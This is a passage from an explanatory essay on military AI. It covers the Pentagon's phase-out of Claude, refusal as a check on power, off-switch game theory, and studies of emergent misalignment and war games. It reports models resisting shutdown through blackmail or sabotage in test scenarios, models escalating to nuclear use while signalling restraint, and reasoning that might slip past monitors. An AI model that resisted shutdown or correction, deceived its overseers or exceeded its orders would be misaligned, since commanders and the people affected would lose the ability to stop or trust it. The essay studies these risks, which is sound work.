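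On 27 February, Hegseth ordered the department to stop using Claude but required Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, in a post that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted.

Officials and outsiders disagreed about how hard the removal would be. Michael expected minimal disruption, MeriTalk reported. Capacity reported an estimate that it would take 18 months, because engineers would have to rework systems and have them recertified under strict security rules. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Air Force Times (2026)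 described military staff who resisted by delaying the switch because they thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and others who planned to return to it once the dispute was over.

In a memo in early March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the department 180 days to phase out its use of Anthropic's products. Officials were to start with systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). CBS News reported that only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical activities.

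Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August and Davies's 180-day deadline on 2 September. But on 2 April Davies issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and moved his deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk, probably because Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures a week earlier.

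Orders also moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove all of those products by 1 September. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could be difficult even for a willing company, because software firms build on one another's products. A contractor might use a planning tool for years without knowing it relies on Claude.

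Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, 195 days after Hegseth's order. He said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) has the fullest account. There seems to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met its deadline. The removal went much faster than the 18-month estimate but overran the original six months.

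Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he negotiated against Anthropic and is not a neutral judge. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That comparison is unfair to the replacement models, because the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, such as its lack of access to an email inbox.

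It took these months to replace Claude, but the Pentagon could have cut off its users' access quickly. The Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency, blocked access on the day of Trump's order. Cutting off Pentagon users in the middle of a war, however, would have taken away tools they relied on. If Claude had started giving dangerously bad advice in March, commanders would have had to choose between a faulty tool and a sudden gap in their intelligence work. They might well have kept using Claude, especially if the errors were occasional and hard to see.

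The Pentagon's remedy is to buy from several companies. Michael promised that the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one model, and Rand Waldron, a vice president at Oracle, said officials wanted to replace Anthropic with "four model providers" (Defense One, *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026). Having several suppliers should make it much easier to withdraw any one model. It would help less if every supplier's model had the same weakness, which is plausible because developers train their models by similar methods on similar data.

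If a military has to switch off its AI tools, its staff need to be able to work without any large model, and they will lose that skill unless they practise. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. A headquarters could run an exercise each month with its AI tools switched off and measure how much slower it becomes. If the slowdown grows every year, the force is losing its ability to stop using the tools.

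### When no soldier is there to refuse

People can also stop a military operation by refusing to take part. In his February interview with the New York Times, Amodei said that the constitutional protections in an armed force depend partly on people who would disobey an illegal order, and that fully autonomous weapons may remove those protections. In his January essay, he warned that AI tools need so few operators that leaders could get around the safeguards against turning an army on its own people. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its ruling that he had called in the essay for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

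Unlike Amodei's objection about reliability, this one becomes stronger as models improve, because a leader planning a coup would want weapons that work.

Soldiers' refusals to obey orders have sometimes mattered a great deal. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. But soldiers also obey terrible orders. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the authorities imprisoned him and other officers led the troops in.

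The historian Christopher Browning studied a case in which refusing was unusually easy. In July 1942 the commander of a German reserve police battalion told his men they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish town, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men took the offer at first. More dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day.

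Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience in the 1960s help explain both kinds of case. Milgram told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which were fake, and 26 out of 40 continued to the highest voltage. In another version, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused partway through, and only 4 out of 40 volunteers continued to the end. Later researchers have questioned how many volunteers believed the shocks were real. If people often refuse because they see others refuse, both the number of people an order has to pass through and their individual courage matter.

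Suppose each person has a 10% chance of refusing a particular order. Of 10,000 soldiers, about 1,000 would refuse, and they could warn others, block a road or talk to journalists. If five operators control an autonomous force of the same strength, the chance that all five comply is 59%. A leader could also choose the five for their loyalty, which is impossible with an army of ordinary size.

Autonomous forces would still need mechanics, drivers and people to load weapons, and any of them could refuse. They would have less reason to, though, because someone who charges batteries at a depot may not know where the drones are going. Remote control already concentrates power to some extent, but a pilot watching through a camera still knows what the order means.

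The argument also has a more serious weakness, which is that soldiers disobey good orders as well as bad ones. They stage coups against elected governments and commit atrocities that their commanders forbade. Machines that simply obeyed would do neither, so a civilian government that feared its generals might reasonably prefer them. Whether that makes people safer depends on whether soldiers are more dangerous than whoever commands them.

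Amodei's argument holds even if people usually obey orders, because it only requires that refusal sometimes prevents a disaster, and the Moscow case suggests that it does. But the argument applies much more to some weapons than others. Drones that could hold a capital city against its own inhabitants would remove a very important check on power, while automating the job of shooting down missiles heading for a ship removes none, because no sailor would refuse to do it.

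A legislature could require consent from someone outside the chain of command before anyone used autonomous weapons inside the country. This would be a better safeguard than copying the rule that two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. That rule guards well against one rogue officer, but the danger here is an order from the top, and both officers are supposed to carry out such an order if it is valid. A legislature could also limit how many armed drones one person may direct, but that would give up much of their appeal, since the Pentagon's swarm contest was meant to let one person direct many vehicles.

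Developers might instead train the machines to refuse illegal orders. This would restore a limited check, but the software would have to judge legality from whatever information its commanders chose to give it. A machine that can refuse an order to attack might also refuse an order to stop.

### How far commanders' interests protect everyone else

Commanders have strong reasons of their own to want weapons they can stop. In October 1944 the American submarine USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship, but the torpedo curved back and sank the Tang, killing most of its crew. Navies have since fitted torpedoes with devices that disable them if they turn around. A drone that fails to respond to a recall could similarly kill its own side's troops, or break a ceasefire.

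Armed forces care about keeping control of their weapons, and official policy reflects this. In his June order on AI in national security, Trump asked for systems that are steerable and controllable. Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense (2026) that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". Arms makers also use control as a selling point. IAI, for example, advertises that operators of its Harop can abort an attack.

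A military has the strongest interest in being able to stop a system when the system's failures hurt its own forces. After the Patriot shootdowns, the victims' governments investigated, and they had wreckage, flight records and witnesses. When an army kills a civilian who was mistakenly listed as a target, it may never find out, and its officers have less reason to investigate or to slow down a review that seems to be producing results.

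Commanders also want weapons that obey them. That helps when a drone malfunctions, but it doesn't protect people the commander means to harm. Even a perfectly reliable stop button doesn't reduce the danger of an illegal order from the top if whoever gave the order also controls the button.

Some commanders will give up the ability to call off an attack because radios cost money, add weight and send transmissions that can reveal a drone's position. The Russian drones found in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so their designers had accepted that nobody could recall them. Russia lost little by that choice, because the drones were flying away from its own troops and towards a Ukrainian city. A commander sending the same drones over friendly soldiers would have much more reason to fit them with radios.

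## Whether military training makes a model resist being stopped

A radio link cannot stop a weapon if its software ignores the command. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. The operator sometimes called off an attack, which kept the drone from earning points, so the drone attacked the operator. Newspapers around the world repeated the story. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that the Air Force had never run such a simulation, and that he had been describing a thought experiment.

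The story is therefore not evidence about any real weapon, but in theory a system built to achieve a goal may achieve more of it if nobody can stop it. There seems to be no published experiment on whether training a model for combat makes it more likely to resist being stopped, so the evidence has to come from general-purpose models.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

Suppose an army tells an AI agent to keep a supply route open for 30 days, and the agent ranks its plans by their chance of success. It estimates a 90% chance if it keeps running and 60% if someone switches it off on day 10. It therefore ranks a plan that prevents the switch-off above one that allows it, even though nobody mentioned survival in the instructions.

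Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have such tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the argument, writing that some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Staying in operation is one such aim, because an agent that still exists can do more to achieve its goal. Bostrom disliked the word "drives" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue an intermediate aim without having one, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

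Bostrom thought that keeping the same goals was in a sense more basic than survival. Software can copy itself, so losing one copy may do little harm to an agent's goal, but an agent whose goal was changed would stop working towards the original one. If this is right, an agent might let someone switch off a server but resist being retrained.

The argument applies only to agents that have a goal extending into the future, some representation that people could stop them, and a way to make stopping them harder. A drone's target detector has none of these, but an agent that plans a month of supplies and can run commands on the headquarters' computers might have all three.

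It is also unclear how strong the tendency would be. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the earlier arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to give them a mathematical form. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis. Gallow found that even an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. But a bias is weaker than a near-certainty, and developers do not select a model's goals at random. They train models on human writing and then on examples of good behaviour, which may or may not counteract the tendency.

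### The off-switch game

A machine can also have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this happens, using a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth some amount, U, to the person. Its goal is the best result for the person, but it is unsure what U is. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the switch.

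The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. A perfectly rational person allows good actions and stops bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with such a person Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because the person's decision gives the robot information about U, and more information never makes a rational decision worse on average.

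Suppose, for illustration, that a drone's software estimates a 70% chance that its target is a military truck, which would be worth +10 to attack, and a 30% chance that it is a civilian bus, which would be worth −20. If the software attacks without human approval, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it defers to someone who always recognizes a bus and stops the attack, the expected value rises to 7.

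Waiting loses nothing in the original game, but in a war the truck might drive away. If waiting forfeits a share d of the gain, deferring yields 7(1 − d), which is more than 1 until d reaches about 86%, so the software would do better to wait even if most of the trucks escaped.

The result changes if the designer scores the attack differently. If hitting a bus counts as only −5, attacking without asking yields 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, and deferring scores higher only while d is below 21%. The table shows three more cases.

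| What the software is designed to assume | Value of attacking alone | Value of deferring without delay | Share of the gain at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of a truck, bus scored at −20 | 1 | 7 | 86% |
| 70% chance of a truck, bus scored at −5 | 5.5 | 7 | 21% |
| 70% chance of a truck, bus not scored at all | 7 | 7 | 0% |
| 95% chance of a truck, bus scored at −20 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 11% |
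| Certain that it is a truck | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The last two rows show the effect of confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an agent overconfident about the value of its actions "will be difficult to correct". If the real chance of a truck is 70% and the software estimates it at 95%, the software will bypass its operator in many cases where it should wait. A classifier that gives confident scores in an unfamiliar scene would cause this error.

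The operator's reliability also matters. If the operator makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, whatever the target is, deferring yields 4.4 with the −20 score, compared with 1 from attacking alone. With the −5 score, deferring yields 5.3, compared with 5.5 from attacking alone. An operator who approves everything gives the software no information, so deferring gains nothing, and any delay makes it worse than attacking alone. Overworked reviewers who approve targets without checking them would therefore weaken a system's incentive to wait for their decision.

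The researchers gave the example of a toddler alone in a self-driving car as a bad judge who should not have an off switch. They showed that a machine's incentive to defer depends on the balance between its uncertainty and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended this to people who make mistakes in any pattern, and found that five statistics about the machine's beliefs and the person's errors determine what the machine will do.

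Making a machine more doubtful than the evidence justifies makes it less useful past a certain point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows faster when the machine has more actions to choose from. An army comparing two products might prefer the one that asks fewer questions, without noticing that it does so because it is overconfident.

### Rewarding speed and completed missions

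The calculation suggests that military priorities could make a system harder to stop in two ways, even if nobody intends it to resist its operators. Valuing speed makes waiting a greater disadvantage, and scoring completed missions while giving little weight to mistakes reduces what the system gains by asking.

Today's models do not normally work out such sums before they act. They are trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to a high score. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 1,000 simulated missions in which a stop command arrives partway through. In 990 missions the agent stops and scores 0 because it did not finish. In the other ten it overlooks the command, finishes the mission and scores 1. Training will then make the agent more likely to overlook stop commands.

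A developer could avoid this by giving full reward for stopping when told to, or by leaving interrupted missions out of the score. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that certain learning methods can learn the best behaviour as if the interruptions had never happened. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust an agent's goal so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent with no preference between disabling its switch and switching itself off, and an army doesn't want an agent guarding a base to do either.

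In war, an enemy could also send a fake stop command, so a developer might have a legitimate reason to train a military agent to reject suspicious orders. The agent would then sometimes reject real ones. If it wrongly rejected 2% of genuine stop commands, that would be 20 in every 1,000. This seems the most plausible way for military training to make a model harder to stop, because the training would have a good purpose and the side effect might look like an acceptable error rate. The remedy is to have separate software check the command's cryptographic signature and stop the agent, so that the agent never has to judge whether the command is real.

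The off-switch game is also limited to a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information about U, and the robot knows that the person might be right when they disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn more, and only then decide whether to act. In a later version, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each player may see only part of the situation. If a drone's camera has recorded a gun that the operator has not seen, the software could calculate that even a perfectly sensible operator would make the wrong choice.

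The robot in the game is trying to do what is best for the person with the switch, who in a war is an operator or a commander. Nothing in the game protects the people on the bus unless the commander gives enough weight to not hitting it.

### Harmful training that spreads

In tests and incidents in 2025 and 2026, AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down or went beyond limits that people had set. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed incidents with its own models partly to a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", which is roughly what the theory predicts. But these were general-purpose models, so the incidents do not show what military training would add.

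Fine-tuning experiments are more informative about this because they compare a model before and after one change. Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known one in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. Afterwards, the model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a small set of selected questions, for example saying that AI should rule over people. The original model gave almost none. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

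Others have reproduced the effect with different models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers partly reversed the damage by shifting the model's internal activity, as it ran, in a direction they had associated with honesty in the undamaged model. This raised honesty above its original level but only roughly halved the misaligned answers, to between 20.8% and 24.2%. A model repaired this way could pass an honesty test while still giving misaligned answers about one time in five.

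Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why a model fine-tuned on a narrow task answers some other questions badly and others well. None of the learning schedules they tried taught the task equally well while doing clearly less harm elsewhere. But they could partly predict where a model would go wrong from its internal activity before the fine-tuning. If that holds for military data, which nobody seems to have tested, a developer could check for likely trouble before training a custom model.

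Training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, but Betley's control experiments suggest that training it to plan attacks would not necessarily do the same. When the person in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, a computer security class, the same code did not make the model broadly misaligned. Without that stated purpose, the model apparently learned from the deceptive context as well as from the code. Military training data might resemble the control, since it would show an officer asking for lawful help and an assistant openly giving it.

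The team also compared its model with one that others had trained to comply with harmful requests. The compliant model refused less but showed much less of the broad hostility. This matters for the "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI. Training a model to stop refusing has its own dangers, but it does not automatically make the model resist its users, and a model that does whatever people ask might be easier to stop.

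The risk looks greater for data that rewards deception, or that shows an assistant hiding the harm it causes. Some military work involves deception, such as writing false messages to mislead an enemy. It is not known whether a model trained on such work would learn to deceive only the enemy, when ordered to, or to deceive people in general. The experiments described here measured models' answers in conversation, not whether they obeyed a command to stop, so applying the results to shutdown means assuming that the two are related.

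### Whether safety training survives the move to military work

A developer normally gives a model safety training before a military customer uses it, so it matters how far that training carries over to unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed public results. The researchers work at Anthropic, so they were studying their employer's product, but they had access to Claude's training that no outsider has.

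They started from a failure seen in fictional scenarios, where Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a colleague, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to protect their goals. In one scenario, the model had the goal of serving American interests, and the company then decided to decommission it. The model wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" and concluded that it had to act, which is almost exactly the staying-on argument.

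Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in the training was mostly responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. The model behaved well in conversations, but the training did not fully carry over when it acted as an agent. They also found that the model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may have been tied to the Claude character.

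Both findings could matter for armed forces, because a military agent would have unusual tools and an integrator might give it a new name and role. Similar gaps could therefore affect it, though extra training could also have closed them in a custom model such as Claude Gov. Outsiders do not know whether the gaps remain, because Kutasov and colleagues did not study military versions.

They then tried several fixes on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave, in scenarios much like the test, lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked about as well, even though the user faced the dilemma in them and the assistant only gave advice. The model trained on these conversations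 also did better on a wider audit.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AI characters who behaved well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the researchers had chosen training tasks that also rewarded harmless behaviour. They say their methods might not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Safety training might therefore survive fine-tuning on military documents, but it cannot be assumed to survive thousands of simulated missions that reward finishing at any cost.

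The most useful result for an army is that training directly on scenarios like those in the test improved the test score without improving behaviour in separate audits. An army might train a model on stop commands until it obeyed every one, then find that it had learned to obey only in drills that looked like the training. Training on many kinds of interruption, and including reasons why people need to be able to stop a machine, would probably work better.

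Seven months later, the head of Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some methods generalized much better than others, but it suggests that the better methods are promising and have not yet solved the problem.

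Lindsey also reported that Anthropic's newest model was much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The blackmail scenario was easy to interpret because the model had written out its motive. If future models reason this way more often, a military monitor that reads only what they write may miss a plan to avoid shutdown. Researchers are developing tools that examine a model's internal activity, but they require access to its weights, which a developer or an army may not want to share with outside investigators.

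### War games

Another group of studies puts models in charge of imaginary countries. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first in 2024, with models that are now out of date. Each model controlled eight countries for two simulated weeks, and all five models tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly. One of the most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which suggests that the training reduced aggression.

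Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program also replaced some choices with more aggressive ones to simulate accidents.

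| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, all through simulated accidents |

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option any of them chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

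The most relevant result here is the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a time limit and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Its median peak on the escalation scale, which ran up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. This resembles the off-switch calculation, in which a drastic action becomes more attractive the more there is to lose by waiting. A safety test without time pressure could therefore have given a very misleading picture of the model.

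The resemblance is only suggestive. The percentages for each model seem to rest on 14 appearances, so 7% is a single game. Deadlines were also built into particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the time limit from the rest of the story. The models were playing leaders in a game that somebody had to win, and some of those leaders were described as risk-takers, so their choices are weak evidence of how they would behave in a real conflict.

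The games also did not test shutdown, because no superior ordered a model to stop. Refusing to concede to an enemy is different from refusing an order from one's own side, and a commander might want a model that won't concede but still stops when ordered. Supervisors should still take seriously that 70% of the actions Claude chose in the middle of the escalation scale were more aggressive than it had signalled. The off-switch game assumes that the robot does exactly what it proposed. Payne's models were misleading an opponent under rules that allowed it, but approving a plan gives a person little control if the system might go further than the plan.

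### The case that armies will get obedient machines

Most weapons software is too narrow to learn to resist being stopped. Training a tank detector on more pictures of tanks will not teach it to plan or to form a representation of its operator. This argument is very strong for nearly all autonomous weapons in use today, including the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia.

One objection to the theory that military training makes a model resist being stopped is that drone software is too narrow for the theory to apply. This objection is less persuasive for the frontier models that developers now supply to headquarters, which can plan, use tools and interpret an order to stop. These models are usually further from the weapon, which gives people more time to intervene. But if armies use them to coordinate swarms, the narrow software on each drone would follow instructions from a model to which the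 theory does apply.

Defenders can also argue that military training ought to make models more obedient. Armies depend on discipline, and they drill soldiers to stop as well as to attack. They can reject a product that ignores orders, and have stronger reasons to do so than most civilian customers. A developer could train a model to treat a ceasefire as a successful end to the mission, and give it a full score for stopping. In the off-switch calculation, this would remove most of the model's reason to carry on. Done well, such training might make the model easier to stop than its civilian version.

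This is a good argument, and nothing in the experiments refutes it, but buyers can select only for what they observe. If two models stop in every test but one would ignore a stop command in a real crisis, the army cannot tell which to reject and may choose the one that completes more missions. Kutasov and colleagues' results show how a model could learn to pass a test without behaving much better outside it. Selection would work better if the testers kept their scenarios from the people who trained the model and varied the deadline, the tools and the person giving the order.

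Obedience also needs a more precise definition. A model that follows every order to attack might not obey an order to stop that arrives late, comes from a different officer, or conflicts with the original mission. Armies have rules about whose orders take priority, and training would have to teach the model those rules, including how they apply when stopping would lose a battle.

An AI developer could test fairly cheaply whether military training makes a model resist being stopped. It could fine-tune three copies of one general-purpose model with the same amount of data. The first would learn civilian logistics, the second would learn military planning with rewards for speed and completed missions, and the third would learn the same military tasks but receive full reward for stopping on command. Testers would then interrupt all three in civilian and military situations unlike their training.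 If only the second copy resisted, the cause would be the rewards, which the developer could change. If both military copies resisted, the cause would be the military material itself, which an army would find much harder to avoid.

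## Competition between states, open models and the search for a treaty

An army might accept a machine that is hard to stop if it believed its enemy already had one. Supporters of military AI work mostly defend it by arguing that rivals will build such systems anyway, so a country or company that abstains gives them an advantage. Google cited global competition when it dropped its weapons pledge. Even Amodei, who refused to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons, wanted the Pentagon to have it for most other work.

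This defence combines the claim that an armed force needs AI with the claim that it needs AI that can attack without a person's approval. A simple game shows the difference between the two claims.

### Two armies and a human check

Suppose two rival armies both use AI, and each decides whether to keep a human check on its attacks or drop it. Four numbers matter:

- *g* is what an army gains by being the only side to drop the check, mostly through speed.
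- *l* is what an army loses by being the only side to keep it.
- *c* is the expected cost to an army of its own weapons failing when nobody can stop them.
- *e* is the extra danger when both sides' weapons react to each other faster than people can follow.

The table gives one army's score in each case. The rival's scores mirror it.

| | Rival keeps the check | Rival drops the check |
|---|---|---|
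| Army keeps the check | 0 | −*l* |
| Army drops the check | *g* − *c* | −*c* − *e* |

If the rival keeps its check, the army does better by dropping its own when *g* is greater than *c*. If the rival drops its check, the army does better by dropping its own when *l* is greater than *c* + *e*.

With the illustrative values *g* = *l* = 4 and *c* = *e* = 1, the army scores 3 instead of 0 by dropping the check if its rival keeps its own, and −2 instead of −4 if the rival drops its own. It therefore drops the check either way. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up at −2 when they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Under these assumptions, the supporters are right that restraint by one side alone only makes that side worse off.

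The next table keeps *g* at 4 and *e* at 1 but changes the other two numbers.

| Assumption | Keep or drop if the rival keeps | Keep or drop if the rival drops | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons rarely fail (*c* = 1, *l* = 4) | 0 or 3 | −4 or −2 | Drop the check |
| Weapons often fail (*c* = 5, *l* = 4) | 0 or −1 | −4 or −6 | Keep the check |
| Weapons often fail, but falling behind is disastrous (*c* = 5, *l* = 8) | 0 or −1 | −8 or −6 | Do what the rival does |

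In the second row, an army's fear of its own weapons is enough to make it keep the check without a treaty. But *c* includes only the harm that the army cares about. An army that worries about its own troops but not about foreign civilians will have a low *c* for drones that fly away from its lines.

In the third row, the outcome depends on what each army believes about its rival. If an army thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival has dropped its check, keeping its own check scores −8*q* on average and dropping it scores −1 − 5*q*, so keeping is better only while *q* is below one third. Two armies that would both prefer to keep people in charge could each drop the check because of a mistaken intelligence report about the other. Exaggerating a rival's progress is therefore dangerous, and even modest reassurance could help.

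The prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape, but verification can change the result. Suppose the armies agree to keep the check, and an army caught cheating loses 6 through sanctions and lost allies. Cheating gains 3, so an army should expect a net loss from cheating once the chance of getting caught is more than 50%.

Repeated dealings can also help. Suppose each army keeps its check until it catches the other cheating, then drops it for good. An army that cheats gains 3 in the first round and loses 2 in every round after that, so it is no better off overall if the chance of another round is at least 60%. But if cheating stays hidden for five rounds, that chance has to be about 90%. An army that expects a single decisive war has little reason to protect future cooperation.

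### Whether the race is real

Rivals are building such weapons, and Russia has already used drones that nobody could recall. But most of the available evidence is about the value of adding AI, not the value of removing the person, which is what *g* and *l* measure. In Ukraine, the reported rise in success rates came mainly from drones that followed a target a person had picked, so an army could get most of that improvement and still keep a human check.

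Keeping a person in charge puts an army at a greater disadvantage when the radio link fails far from the operator, or when missiles are seconds away. Ship-defence guns have fired automatically for decades, and few people oppose them because they target objects rather than people. The hard cases are long-range drones that find and attack vehicles, and swarms too large for anyone to direct each drone. No one has publicly measured how much an army would lose in these cases by keeping a person in charge.

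An AI developer is in a different position from a state because it is one supplier among several. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's deadline. A developer could conclude from this that refusing is pointless, but the presence of other suppliers also means that refusing does its country little harm, which weakens the argument that it has a patriotic duty to accept every use.

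### Developers outside the United States

The best-documented case in China involves DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its models. In October 2025, Reuters used patents, research papers and purchasing records to report that the People's Liberation Army and its suppliers were adopting DeepSeek's models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. That speed is little evidence of whether the assessments were good, and tenders and patents are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it has in service. There seems to be no documented attack by a Chinese autonomous weapon, but this is weak evidence of restraint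 because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

Russia has less capable general-purpose models and has concentrated on narrow software for drones, which depends on foreign hardware. Ukrainian intelligence reported that the V2U drone carried a Chinese-made board with an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, and Nvidia identified the same computer in wrecks like the Zaporizhzhia drone. American technology is therefore inside Russian autonomous weapons, but as a cheap computer that anyone can buy through a reseller rather than a frontier model supplied by an American AI developer.

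Europe's best-known company in this field is Helsing, a German defence start-up founded in 2021. Carrer and colleagues describe it as one of the "unicorns" of a European industry that is attracting a flood of private capital and NATO funding as investors abandon their taboos about weapons. Helsing makes the HX-2, a strike drone for Ukraine and other customers. The company says that the drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a continuous data connection, and that a human stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. These claims are compatible if a person picks the target before the link fails, but not if the drone finds a new target afterwards, because someone "on the loop" needs a link to veto an attack.

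General-purpose AI developers are also involved in military AI in Europe. Mistral, the French company best known for its language models, announced in February 2025 that it would develop defence models with Helsing, a weapons maker that trains its own AI. The companies described models that take in images and language and produce actions. Such models seem closer to a weapon's controls than a chatbot for staff officers would be, but the announcement did not show that any of them was flying a weapon.

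Israel combines its own systems, such as the Harop and Lavender, with American commercial services. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was almost 200 times higher than in the week before the attack of 7 October 2023. The military used the models to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which intelligence staff could compare with the output of Israeli targeting systems. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, which had apparently accessed the models through Microsoft's cloud.

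### Models that no supplier can withdraw

A supplier that controls the servers can cut off services to a customer, as Microsoft later did in Israel. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere, so Microsoft could not end the surveillance by withdrawing its service.

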